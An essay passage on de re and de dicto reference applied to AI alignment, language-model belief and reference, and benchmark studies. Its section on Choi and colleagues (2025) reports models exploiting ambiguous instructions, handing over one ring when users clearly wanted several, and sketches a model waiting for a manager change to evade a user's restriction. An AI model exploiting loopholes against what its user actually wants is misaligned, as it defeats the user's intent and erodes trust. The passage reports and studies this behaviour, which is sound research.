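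Another rule requires an i17 to "self-distract" (perhaps a slip for "self-destruct") if it becomes aware of someone who is aware of its presence. The paper describes the robot's awareness as de dicto here too, but the formula requires a particular observer whom the robot knows has noticed it. If an alarm told the robot that somebody had seen it, but not who, the rule would apply as described but not as formalized.

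### Apples and oranges

The distinction also matters when an AI tries to do what someone wants, because it can be mistaken about what that is. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that by *alignment*, or *intent alignment*, he means that an AI is trying to do what you want it to do. He had earlier explained that he intends this de dicto. Suppose an AI thinks its operator likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the AI as aligned because it is trying to do what the operator wants. On the de re reading, it would not be aligned, because the operator wants oranges and the AI isn't trying to buy them.

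The two readings come apart in both directions. Suppose the operator wants oranges, and compare three machines.

| What the machine is trying to do | What it believes she wants | De dicto: trying to do what she wants? | De re: trying to do the thing she wants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy whatever she wants | apples | yes | no |
| Buy whatever she wants | oranges | yes | yes |
| Buy oranges, whatever she wants | apples | no | yes |

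The third machine brings home the right fruit today, but if she develops a taste for pears, it will keep buying oranges even after she tells it. The first machine makes a mistake today but will buy oranges once somebody corrects it. This is a good reason to prefer the de dicto reading of the machine's aim, since people's wants change and nobody can list them all in advance.

On the de dicto reading, a machine that tries to do what its operator wants is aligned, however bad the results of its false beliefs about what she wants. One that wrongly believes she wants her old photographs deleted, and deletes them, is as well aligned as one that buys the wrong fruit. Christiano accepts this. For him, alignment concerns an assistant's motives, so knowing everything about its operator would make an assistant better but not more aligned. He adds that an aligned AI would try to follow its operator's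 preferences about when to clarify her wishes. Whether it should ask depends on how much the decision matters to her, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. By that standard, it should probably buy the apples without asking but ask about the photographs, though it could also misjudge whether to ask.

Some critics objected that the definition leaves out equally urgent problems. An AI that wanted to help could still persuade people of false moral arguments, or give them new powers faster than their moral judgement could keep up. Under Christiano's definition, these are failures of competence. He agreed that a definition shouldn't decide which research matters most, but still thought it useful to separate the AI's motives from the other problems. He also acknowledged that the de re reading is defensible. Somebody who buys a machine to do her shopping cares about which fruit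 it brings home as well as what it intended, so a test of the machine as a product must use the de re reading.

Before the machine can act, it has to find out which fruit "what she wants" refers to, just as Moore's agent has to find out which numbers "the combination of the safe" refers to. If it has a false belief about which fruit she wants, it will go to the wrong shelf even though its motives are good.

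The phrase "what the operator wants" contains a second description, "the operator". Suppose Ines owns the machine and a thief steals her password. If the machine aims to do what the operator wants, and the operator is whoever has logged in, it should now obey the thief. If it aims to do what Ines wants, it should refuse as soon as it notices that someone else is using it. But a machine that serves Ines de re will not serve the buyer if she sells it. A designer may therefore want the machine to adapt to changes in what Ines wants, but to keep serving her in particular until a separate procedure transfers it to someone else.

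All this assumes that the machine is trying to do something. Christiano warns that we can't simply infer what an AI is trying to do from the objective its designers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but most people are not trying to have as many descendants as possible. Whether language models have beliefs or aims at all is a further question.

### Copying what people want

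A machine could instead learn human values from what people do and adopt them as its own. One method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers which wants would explain a person's behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is more or less rational. Phil Goetz argues that such a machine would have to settle whether the wants it finds are de re, de dicto or de se.

He takes the observation that people care about the suffering of humans, and gives three interpretations:

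- De re: people care about humans, that is, about these particular creatures.
- De dicto: people care about whatever has a certain property, such as being able to reason, and humans have it.
- De se: people care about "us".

If the machine copies the first of these, it will care about humans. If it copies the second, it will care about anything that has the property, and it may conclude that machines have more of it than humans do. If it copies the third, it will care about "us", but "us" will mean machines.

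Goetz thinks that the de se interpretation is the most plausible account of human values. He argues that it would be a strange coincidence if people had considered every species on Earth and happened to pick their own. An accurate copy of human values would therefore be the most dangerous one. The obvious repair is to replace "us" with a reference to humans throughout, but he doubts that this would leave the machine's other values intact. People have reasons for their values, and many of these reasons depend on the thought that something is good for us. Without that thought, the machine would have many separate values with no justification, and Goetz fears that it would hold them as rigidly as a fanatic. He doesn't claim to have shown that the repair is impossible.

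His notation has a history in AI. *Quasi-Indicators, Knowledge Reports*, from 1986, deals with reports such as "Oscar knows that he himself is rich". Normally, if someone knows that p, we can conclude that p. Here we would conclude "he himself is rich", which is no longer about Oscar. A program that reasons about other people's knowledge therefore has to replace "he himself" with "Oscar" when it takes the sentence out of the report. Goetz's machine has to do the same with reports of what someone wants.

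A critic replied that inverse reinforcement learning already does this. A machine that watches a person reach for a biscuit learns the goal that *this person* gets a biscuit, and it wouldn't learn to want one for itself unless someone specifically built it to. The method describes the person's wants using a model of the world that represents the person and the machine separately, so the "I" in the person's want becomes a reference to that person. The critic conceded that the problem might arise for vaguer proposals in which a machine would "learn human values" and then want whatever is good according to those values.

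Goetz answered that the biscuit example is too simple, because to help sensibly the machine needs to know why the person wants a biscuit, how hungry they are and how much they care about their health. He added that, for values in general, we often want the machine to act as a person would, rather than to get the person to do something.

The reply seems right about biscuits. A helper can pursue "she gets the biscuit" without having her first-person thought, as long as it doesn't lose track of who she is. The reply works less well for values that cover a whole class of beings. In nearly everything the machine can observe, the creatures that people help are human, have the valued property and belong to "us", so all three interpretations fit the evidence equally well. They differ only about beings that hardly occur in the evidence, such as the machine itself, so more observations of the same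 kind won't settle which is right.

Goetz's argument against the de re interpretation also seems to matter less than he suggests. The interpretation may be a poor explanation of why people care about humans, but that doesn't make it a poor goal for a machine, because the designers don't need the machine to care about humans for the same reasons people do.

A machine with Christiano's de dicto aim tries to do what its operator wants, so it doesn't have to copy her concern for "us". It does need to know whom she includes in "us", but it can ask her.

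## Can a language model know anything about a particular thing?

A chatbot asked where the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano taught will probably answer Turin. It may still not know this about Peano, for either of two reasons. It may have no beliefs, and therefore no knowledge. Or it may have beliefs that are only about whoever fits a description, like Ralph's belief about the shortest spy. The word "Peano" in the answer could refer to Peano even if the chatbot has no beliefs, just as the name on a gravestone refers to somebody although the gravestone has no beliefs.

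People also use "language model" to mean two things. In the strict sense, it is a function that takes a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, calls this the bare-bones model. People also use the term for a chatbot, which is a program built around that function. The program repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, and it takes turns with a user.

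### Does it have beliefs?

According to *interpretationism*, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) take a good explanation to be, roughly, a simple one that predicts accurately in a wide range of situations, including ones that never arise. Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does, because gravity predicts far more. Cell biology might explain why a woman buys a coffee, but it is much simpler to say that she wants one and believes the café sells it. If the hypothesis that a chatbot believes Peano taught in Turin predicts its answers about Peano equally well, then on this view it has that belief.

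The obvious objection to interpretationism is that it disregards how a system produces its behaviour. A program that looked up every reply in a huge list of prepared answers could behave just like a believer, but many people would deny that it believed anything. A more practical difficulty is that chatbots choose their tokens partly at random. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) point out in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, a chatbot can therefore give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions. If it says Turin today and Bologna tomorrow, neither belief explains its behaviour well.

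Representational accounts look inside the system instead, for states that do the job by which List and Pettit define a group's beliefs, that of representing the world and guiding action. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation:

- the state carries information about the world;
- it helps to cause the system's behaviour;
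- the system reasons with it in roughly the way people reason;
- its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents;
- it arose through some process of selection, such as evolution or training.

They argue that language models meet all five, and their main example is Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues (2023) trained this model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. They then trained *probes*, separate classifiers whose only input is the model's internal activity, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

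A probe could succeed even if the model didn't represent the board. If the probe had learnt the rules of Othello during its own training, it could read the past moves off the model's activity and compute the position itself. To rule this out, Li and colleagues altered the activity that the probes had used to identify a square. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which is good evidence that the model itself uses this activity to predict moves.

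The match between Othello-GPT's internal states and a game of Othello is not yet evidence that the model has a belief about a particular thing. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that beliefs also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those suggestive but inconclusive. They also note that different things can share a structure, so structure alone doesn't settle what a state represents. Othello-GPT's states fit a game played on a wooden board, the same game played on a screen, and a game nobody ever played, and nothing inside the model picks out one of them.

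Shanahan prefers to ask when it is appropriate to use the word "belief". He thinks the word is misleading for a bare-bones model, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. In his view it is more appropriate for a chatbot, more so for systems that also take in images, retrieve web pages or run programs, and most appropriate for a robot. In his example, a person can cross the room, look inside a pot and report whether it is full, but a simple chatbot can't. He thinks the word originally belongs to situations like this, where someone finds something out and then acts and speaks differently.

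But people have many beliefs they could never check by going to look, including all their beliefs about Peano. Shanahan can reply that these people can at least investigate *some* things. A harder problem for him is that usage changes. If everyone comes to say without hesitation that chatbots believe things, it is unclear whether we will have learnt something about chatbots or merely changed how we use the word "believe".

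David Chalmers makes a more ambitious proposal in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He discusses *thought logging*, which would record an AI system's propositional attitudes. This requires a *psychosemantics*, a theory of the physical conditions under which a system has a given attitude. If we had a complete psychosemantics and knew everything about a network's workings and the relevant facts about its surroundings, we should be able to determine what it believes and wants. Chalmers thinks partial theories, limited to certain systems or attitudes, are likely to be possible.

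No complete theory exists, so for now the entries in a log depend on which theory its maker assumes. Goldstein and Levinstein describe recent work by Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who trained language models to take in a network's activity and answer questions about it in ordinary English. Such a model comes closer to a thought log than a probe that only classifies squares does. But the worry about probes applies here too, because a model that can answer questions in English has a great deal of knowledge of its own and may supply some of the content it reports.

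The surroundings Chalmers mentions matter a lot for de re belief. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is not H2O but another chemical, XYZ. People there use the word "water" for XYZ. Suppose people on both planets wrote exactly the same texts before anyone had studied the chemistry, and each group trained a language model on its texts in the same way. The two networks could be exactly the same. If one has beliefs about H2O and the other about XYZ, we couldn't tell by inspecting the networks alone.

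### Do its words refer to anything?

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that the history of a language model's words may be enough to make those words refer to things. They rely on *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. In their example, which Ostertag (2025) discusses in *Language Models and Externalism*, Luke reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats the sentence. He knows nothing else about Peano, but Kurt Gödel proved this, not Peano. Luke has still said something false about Peano, because his use of the name goes back through the article and earlier speakers to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they would not have said anything about anyone.

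A common argument is that language models can't refer to things because they receive only strings of symbols, and a symbol's form doesn't show what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people have already used these strings to refer, so when a model produces the word "Peano", this use traces back to Peano just as Luke's does. They don't claim to have settled the matter, since it depends on whether a model can belong to a linguistic community as Luke does.

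Mandelkern and Linzen rely on Saul Kripke's account of names, but Ostertag objects that Kripke required more than a causal chain. Each person who picks up a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is causally connected to the emperor but isn't talking about him. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that such an intention may be necessary, but they argue that it would have to be very undemanding, since most speakers couldn't describe it. They leave open whether models can have it.

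Ostertag also argues that history alone can't explain why a word refers to one thing and not another. The history of "water" involves H2O and not XYZ, so it can explain why we don't refer to XYZ, but not why we refer to water rather than oxygen, because oxygen was also present whenever people used the word in the presence of water. Names have the same problem, since everybody who met Peano also met Peano's head. This shows that history isn't enough, but any account of human reference faces the same problem, and whatever solves it for people (perhaps the way they sort things into kinds) might have an equivalent in a model.

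In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy (2024) reply as *internalists*, who explain meaning by what goes on in speakers' minds. They accept a restricted version of the argument for proper names and words for natural kinds, but deny that it extends to the rest of language. "Democracy" doesn't trace back to an object in the world. "Here" refers to a place only if the speaker is somewhere, and it is unclear where a language model is. They also object that a model processes tokens, not words. One tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and "lessness" has no history of use as an expression.

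Baggio and Murphy also hold, following P. F. Strawson, that people, rather than words, refer to things. A reader sees the same shapes in Luke's message and the ants' trail but takes them to have different origins. Even so, Baggio and Murphy still want to judge a model's output as true or false. If "Peano" in a machine-written biography referred to nobody, we couldn't say that the biography gets Peano's life wrong.

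The restriction to names and natural kinds only slightly weakens the externalist's case for de re knowledge, because the question mostly arises with names. Strawson's point is more damaging. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, if it works, shows that a *word* is connected to Peano, not that the model has Peano in mind. A photocopy of Luke's message would be connected to Peano in much the same way.

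### Libraries that coin names

Lederman and Mahowald develop a view they call *bibliotechnism* from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of language models to libraries and printing presses. On this view, a model has no beliefs or intentions, and its words have only *derivative* meaning, which comes from the people who wrote its training text and prompts. The central comparison is with a photocopier, whose copies have derivative meaning even when no one supervises the copying. If a page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare into a faulty photocopier that makes copies by accident, the copies still refer to Shakespeare.

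Language models write sentences that nobody has written before, so copying alone can't explain their output. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it means something, because the program takes the name from one human text and the structure from another. A program that printed words at random might produce a sensible sentence by luck, but the words would not together make a statement. Language models resemble the first program, since they reliably turn intelligible input into intelligible output.

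New *names* are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before. In a second task, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts. Because the picture itself is new, no earlier text can have referred to it. Lederman and Mahowald assume that models can do this and don't test how reliably.

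A bibliotechnist could look for the missing human intention elsewhere, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- *The people who rated the model's answers during training.* They suspect that models without this training would do just as well.
- *The model's creators.* A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful text.
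- *The user who wrote the prompt.* Suppose that a random process happened to generate the same prompt. They think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre.
- *The reader.* They find this the most promising option, but it has trouble explaining why marks that the wind leaves in the sand mean nothing, since a reader can understand those too.

A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. If interpretationism is true, the success of this explanation is evidence that the model really has such intentions. Lederman and Mahowald therefore conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs and intentions. But their argument depends heavily on their verdict about the random prompt, and a determined bibliotechnist could deny that anything refers to Robespierre in that case.

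The example also leaves open whether the name is attached to a man or to a description. Much of what GPT-4 wrote about Marion Starlight is also true of Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day. Suppose we asked the model many times who Marion Starlight was, restarting each time from the point just after the description. If it always answered Robespierre, that would suggest it had him in mind all along. If it sometimes answered Saint-Just, it would seem to have written a description that fitted several people and picked one only when asked. "Marion Starlight" would then be more like "the shortest spy" than like a name for somebody. A model that wrote "Robespierre" in its working notes before it began would avoid this problem.

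### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject both the externalist view and the library view. They argue that an expression has a meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has certain intentions, that language models can't have these intentions, and that their outputs are therefore meaningless.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe Sita, who sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her listeners can see what it is and take her to be talking about sports equipment, which would make her statement true. Yet most people would say it is false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant. They argue that this applies to all words, because any sound or mark could belong to many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in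 British English and footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which language she is speaking. She can have such an intention without a conscious thought, as long as her concept, such as Sita's concept of a flying mammal, explains why she uses the word.

For the second premise, they argue that a model has no such concepts. It converts text into numbered tokens, chosen for efficiency, and gives each token one *vector*, a list of numbers, regardless of what the word means in context. The same kind of network can learn to predict protein structures or brain scans, and it cannot distinguish one type of data from another. If it has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to follow which. We find its sentences meaningful because we pretend that a competent speaker produced them, and this pretence is so useful that we can gain knowledge from it.

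The claim about vectors is true only of the first step. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) explains that older systems gave "bank" the same vector whether it meant a riverside or a financial institution, and that the present architecture was designed to fix this. Each layer of the network adjusts a word's vector according to the surrounding words, so "bat" soon has different vectors in a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still reply that these adjusted vectors are open to many interpretations. But neurons are too, and the same kind of neuron processes sounds, smells and words. If that doesn't prevent Sita from having concepts, it is hard to see why it should prevent a network from having them.

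Grindrod also challenges the first premise. He thinks it implausible that models have mental states about things, but denies that this makes their outputs meaningless, because words belong to an existing language and anything that takes part in that language in the right way can use them meaningfully. He applies, among other theories, Gareth Evans's account of names, which separates the *producers* of a naming practice, who deal with the bearer and keep the name attached to that bearer, from the *consumers*, who pick the name up from others. Grindrod thinks models can use names but can't be producers. This fits "Peano" well but "Marion Starlight" less well, because attaching a new name to something is a producer's job.

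Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against the library view by imagining a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and produce the same outputs. So the model is sensitive to patterns and not to what the words mean. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the outputs have no derivative meaning. A photocopier would also print the same marks from a page of English and an identical page of English*, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies usually mean what their originals mean. The better objection to the library view is that models, unlike photocopiers, rearrange what they take in.

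They also raise a difficulty about de re belief. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a name in a model's output refers to whoever is the main source of that name in its training text, then when a model gives a customer called Muhammad his credit score, the name in its reply may refer to a famous boxer. An externalist can answer that the training text isn't the only source of the name. The customer typed his own name into the conversation, and the reply continues his use of it. This answer seems right, and it means that what a model's words refer to can change from one conversation to the next while its weights stay the same.

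### Three conditions and three systems

Philosophers have proposed various links that a thinker must have to a thing to hold a de re belief about it. Three of them are easy to apply to machines. The thing may have to be among the causes of the thinker's idea of it, as Kaplan required. The thinker may have to be able to identify it, that is, tell it apart from other things and keep track of it. Or the thinker may need to perceive it, as in Burge's central cases. The table below applies these conditions to three of the systems that Shanahan ranks, without assuming any published verdicts on machines.

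| | Causal link | Ability to identify | Perceptual contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | yes, to things that people have written about | partly, by name and description | no, except with the text in its input |
| Model with search tools | yes, and it can acquire new links | better, because it can check which thing is meant | no, except with files and web pages |
| Robot with a camera | yes, even to things nobody has written about | yes, if it can follow or recognise the thing | yes |

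A bare model meets the causal condition for Peano. Goldstein and Levinstein make the same point about cats, which cause people to write about them, and this writing shapes the model's internal states. The model has no such link to the pot in your kitchen unless you mention it.

A bare language model can identify things only through what text provides. In 2024, researchers found internal features for specific entities in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Goldstein and Levinstein say that features found this way work across languages and in images as well as text. A feature that responded to Peano under several names would let the model keep facts about him together. But if two mathematicians shared a name and the training text mixed up their biographies, a bare model could not separate them.

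Text is the only thing a bare model comes close to perceiving. If a user asks about "the third line of my message", that line is in the model's input, and what the phrase picks out depends on the context, much as it does with Burge's "that red sphere". The picture made of typed characters is also in the input, so its named parts may be better candidates for de re thought than Robespierre is, although the model has read a great deal about him and nothing about them.

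Search tools mainly help a model identify things. A model that finds two mathematicians with the same name can compare their dates, open further pages and work out which one the user means. But reading more pages about Peano doesn't let the model perceive him. It can get closer to things that exist on a computer. If the question is whether a certain file is empty, the model can open that very file, which is about as close as software gets to direct perception.

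The robot can do that with the pot itself. It meets all three conditions for things it can see and keep track of, but it is no better off than the other two when it comes to Peano. Seeing a thing also doesn't guarantee being able to identify it. If somebody swaps the full pot for an identical empty one while the camera is turned away, the robot is in the same position as the town council after someone moves its numbered tag to the wrong tree.

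These conditions concern the link to the object, but a de re belief also requires a believer. If Shanahan is right about passive systems, a bare model has no beliefs about Peano, however good its link to him. An interpretationist might credit a chatbot with such beliefs based on its answers alone, and the causal link through its training text would then be enough for a philosopher who required nothing more. Burge's perceptual cases require more than this causal link, and only the robot, of the three systems, could have a perceptual de re belief about a pot.

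## How well do language models keep track of who is who and who knows what?

People who disagree about whether language models have beliefs can still agree on some ways of testing them. One kind of test measures how well a model reads, such as whether its answers about "Mary believes that a dentist is singing" allow for there being no such dentist. Another kind examines the model's own information, such as whether the facts it has learnt about Peano are tied to the man or only to the word "Peano". A model could pass the first kind of test and fail the second, just as a clerk may understand every word of a witness statement without knowing anybody it mentions. Reading is easier to test because the experimenter writes the story and so knows the right answer.

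### Is there really a dentist?

*Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?* (Kamath and Bradford, 2023) uses pronouns to test how a model reads sentences that can be either de re or de dicto. One example is "Mary believes that a dentist is singing. I met her." If Mary merely believes that some dentist is singing, there may be no dentist to meet, so "her" has to refer to Mary. If there is a particular dentist whom Mary believes to be singing, "her" could refer to either of them. Replacing "a dentist" with "that dentist" removes the first reading, because "that dentist" refers to a real person whatever Mary believes. Replacing "believes" with "sees" also removes it, because Mary can see a dentist singing only if there is a dentist.

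They tested a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, that had already had extra training in resolving pronouns. Combining 48 verbs, 60 nouns, 30 activities, two names, "a" or "that", and three follow-up sentences gave them 1,036,800 short texts. For each text they took the score that the model gave to Mary as the person met and subtracted the score it gave to the dentist. The typical differences were:

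| | "that dentist" | "a dentist" |
|---|---|---|
| Mary believes, wants, fears … | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Mary sees, hears, notices … | −0.6 | 2.6 |

The preference for Mary is largest where the de dicto reading is possible, as it should be. But the two numbers in the "that dentist" column should be close together, since that dentist is equally real whether Mary sees her or only has beliefs about her. Instead, changing the verb made a difference of 4.7 points in that column, slightly more than the 4.1 points in the other. Kamath and Bradford conclude that RoBERTa is sensitive to the verb and to the article, but not to how they work together.

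Even the part that came out right needs some caution, because details unrelated to the ambiguity also affected the results. The preference for the believer was 1.27 points lower when the believer was Mary instead of John, and the choice of follow-up verb mattered too. Kamath and Bradford also note that the effect of the verb might be limited to verbs of perception. RoBERTa is far smaller than today's chatbots, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

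### The pope in 2010

Statements about time can be ambiguous in the same way as statements about beliefs. When Francis was pope, the sentence "In 2010, the pope was a native speaker of German" could be about Benedict, who was pope in 2010, or about Francis as he was in 2010. Benedict's native language was German and Francis's was Spanish, so the sentence is true only on the first reading, which is de dicto. If "German" were replaced with "Spanish", the sentence would be true only on the second reading, which is de re.

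*Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2023) tests whether language models can choose between the de re and de dicto interpretations of a sentence. One item is about Lars Lervik, who served in a battalion in 2010 and later in a brigade. The model has to choose the likelier interpretation of "The military unit of Lars Lervik was of size class brigade in March 2010". The prompt lists his units with their dates and sizes, gives the current date and adds that units don't change size class, so a gap in the model's general knowledge can't explain a wrong answer. The de re interpretation is correct, but replacing "brigade" with "battalion" would make the de dicto interpretation correct instead.

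When GPT-4 had to answer immediately, it got every de dicto item right but only 20% of the de re items. Its answers followed the de dicto reading almost regardless of the facts. When the prompt told it to reason step by step, it got 99% of the de dicto items and 67% of the de re items right. GPT-3.5 and two open models did worse overall, and none scored above chance on the de re items.

Kamath and Bradford mention a 2021 experiment in which English speakers also accepted de dicto readings more readily than de re ones, so this preference is not strange in itself. But in one of its mistakes, GPT-4 treated a way of identifying someone as part of what the sentence claims about her. The sentence said that the birthplace of the head of state of Prague 6, a district of the city, was Třebíč in November 2001. GPT-4 rejected the reading on which this is about the present office-holder because she did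 not hold the office in 2001. On that reading, the description only has to pick her out now, and the rest of the sentence says something about her in 2001.

When GPT-4 answered immediately, it got every de dicto item right but scored only 60% on the full test, which paired each item with a mirror image. A test with only de dicto items would have missed all of its errors.

### Finding the other reading when it pays

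GPT-4 often failed to consider a second reading, but by 2025 some models could find one when they had a reason to look. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told each of 14 models to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, but to comply with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" rings. Handing over a single ring literally complies with the request, though hardly anyone who asks for some rings wants only one.

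Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it answered correctly every time, so it had not misunderstood the user. All but the smallest models also answered this question correctly every time. Qwen models, which also identified what the user wanted, usually gave away more than one object.

Another experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", which one can bracket in two ways. Each rule decided how many points the model would get in a card game, and Choi and colleagues included a second version of each item with the payoffs reversed. A model that always brackets in the same way gets the better payoff half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the best of the models, which means it changed its reading to suit its interests, though it was far from doing so every time. (A parallel version about tax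 law is harder to interpret, because several models judged that the government would prefer people to pay *less* tax.)

In both experiments the model's instructions supplied the rival goal, so the results are not evidence that models have selfish aims of their own. They are relevant to Christiano's idea of a machine that tries to do what its operator wants, because Llama could say what the user wanted and then act on what the user had literally said. Tests that only ask a model to interpret a request would miss this. Choi and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly asked models directly, and that these studies disagreed about how well models detect ambiguity. Their examples include a 2024 study of *scope ambiguity*, where a sentence's meaning depends on the order of its quantifiers.

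None of these loopholes depends on who or what a description picks out, but one could easily write some that do. A user might say "Don't send this to my manager" the day before getting a new manager. A model with a reason to send the file could wait a day and then send it to the old manager.

### What the user believes and what Mary believes

Ana can believe something false but can only know what is true, so answering "What does Ana believe?" requires knowing what she thinks, not whether she is right. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks that tests whether models keep belief, knowledge and fact apart. The study began with 15 models and had expanded to 24 by the time a journal version was published in 2025.

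James Zou, who led the study with Mirac Suzgun, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). He tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. Although his message contains the answer, ChatGPT asks for more context and explains that the 10% figure is a myth.

The effect can be very large. According to the journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, GPT-4o scored 98.2% when the user's belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. A summary by Nature Asia (2025), published under the same title as the article, compares models from before GPT-4o's release in May 2024 with GPT-4o and later ones:

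| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in checking true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in checking false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Loss when "I believe that …" introduces a false belief instead of a true one | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Loss when "Mary believes that …" does | 15.5% | 1.6% |

Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the person they are talking to, but the last two rows suggest a narrower fault. The newer models have almost no trouble with Mary's false beliefs, so they seem able to separate what someone believes from what is true. When the false belief is the user's, the model probably goes wrong because it tries to correct the belief, as the researchers saw models do. Companies train chatbots not to endorse falsehoods, and a chatbot may treat "Yes, you believe that" as too close to an endorsement.

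If so, the problem is more with how the models respond than with what they understand, but it could still do harm. A psychiatrist, for example, needs to be able to record a patient's delusion without arguing with it.

Another possible explanation is that the model doesn't reliably attribute the user's "I believe" to the user, since "I" refers to whoever is speaking. One could test this by having the user write "The person typing this message believes that …", which refers to the user without using "I". If the gap remained, the word "I" would not be the cause. The comparison would also be worth repeating on the chatbots of 2026, since a company can change how its model corrects people between releases.

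KaBLE tests whether a model keeps track of *who* believes something, but hardly tests whether it keeps track of what the belief is about. A model can tell whether Mary believes that the Earth is flat by comparing the words after "Mary believes that" with the words in the question. This method fails in Ralph's case, where the question may describe the same man differently. A model could therefore answer every question like Mary's correctly and still do very badly on questions about Ralph's beliefs about Ortcutt.

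### "But I don't believe it"

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is an odd thing to say, though it may well be true, since it can rain without my believing it. This is *Moore's paradox*, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore (not the Moore who wrote about opening safes). The usual explanation is that anyone who asserts something presents herself as believing it, so the second half of the sentence contradicts what the speaker conveyed with the first. To see what is wrong, a reader has to think about the speaker's state of mind as well as the weather.

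In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested such sentences on 12 current models: Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. They gave each of 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", the three endings "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" and "but it isn't". The model had to judge whether each sentence makes sense when a woman called Robin says it sincerely. With few exceptions, the models ranked the Moorean sentence ("but I don't believe that") below the one ending "but that's okay" and above the contradiction, as people do.

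The models weren't simply reacting to familiar wording. Rewording the second half of the sentence, or putting other material between the halves, generally made it no more acceptable. When Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding her own comment, the models accepted the same sentence more often, by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. This is the right response, because reading a line aloud doesn't commit Robin to it. The same change of scene raised acceptance of the harmless sentence by only 6 points with reasoning on and 15 with it off.

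Zheng and colleagues then checked whether the models' apparent understanding of Robin came from reasoning about her. They described situations and asked what she would say in each. In one, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most of the models had her say that the skywalk is *not* safe, and ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is". The researchers then reversed the question, telling the models that Robin had said this sentence and asking which situation she might be in. Many of the models that had ruled out the sentence in the skywalk situation now accepted that situation as a possible answer.

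With reasoning switched on, models accepted 27% to 58% of the situations they should have excluded by their own standards, depending on the model family, compared with 2% to 34% with reasoning off. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues suspect that models recall Moore's paradox and apply a rule about it instead of working out what the sentence would require of Robin.

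A defender of the models might expect people to be inconsistent here too. A person told that Robin did utter the sentence may look for a situation that makes it true, such as the skywalk. The experiment has no human figures for this part, so it can't show whether the defender is right. Zheng and colleagues add that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that larger commercial models might do better.

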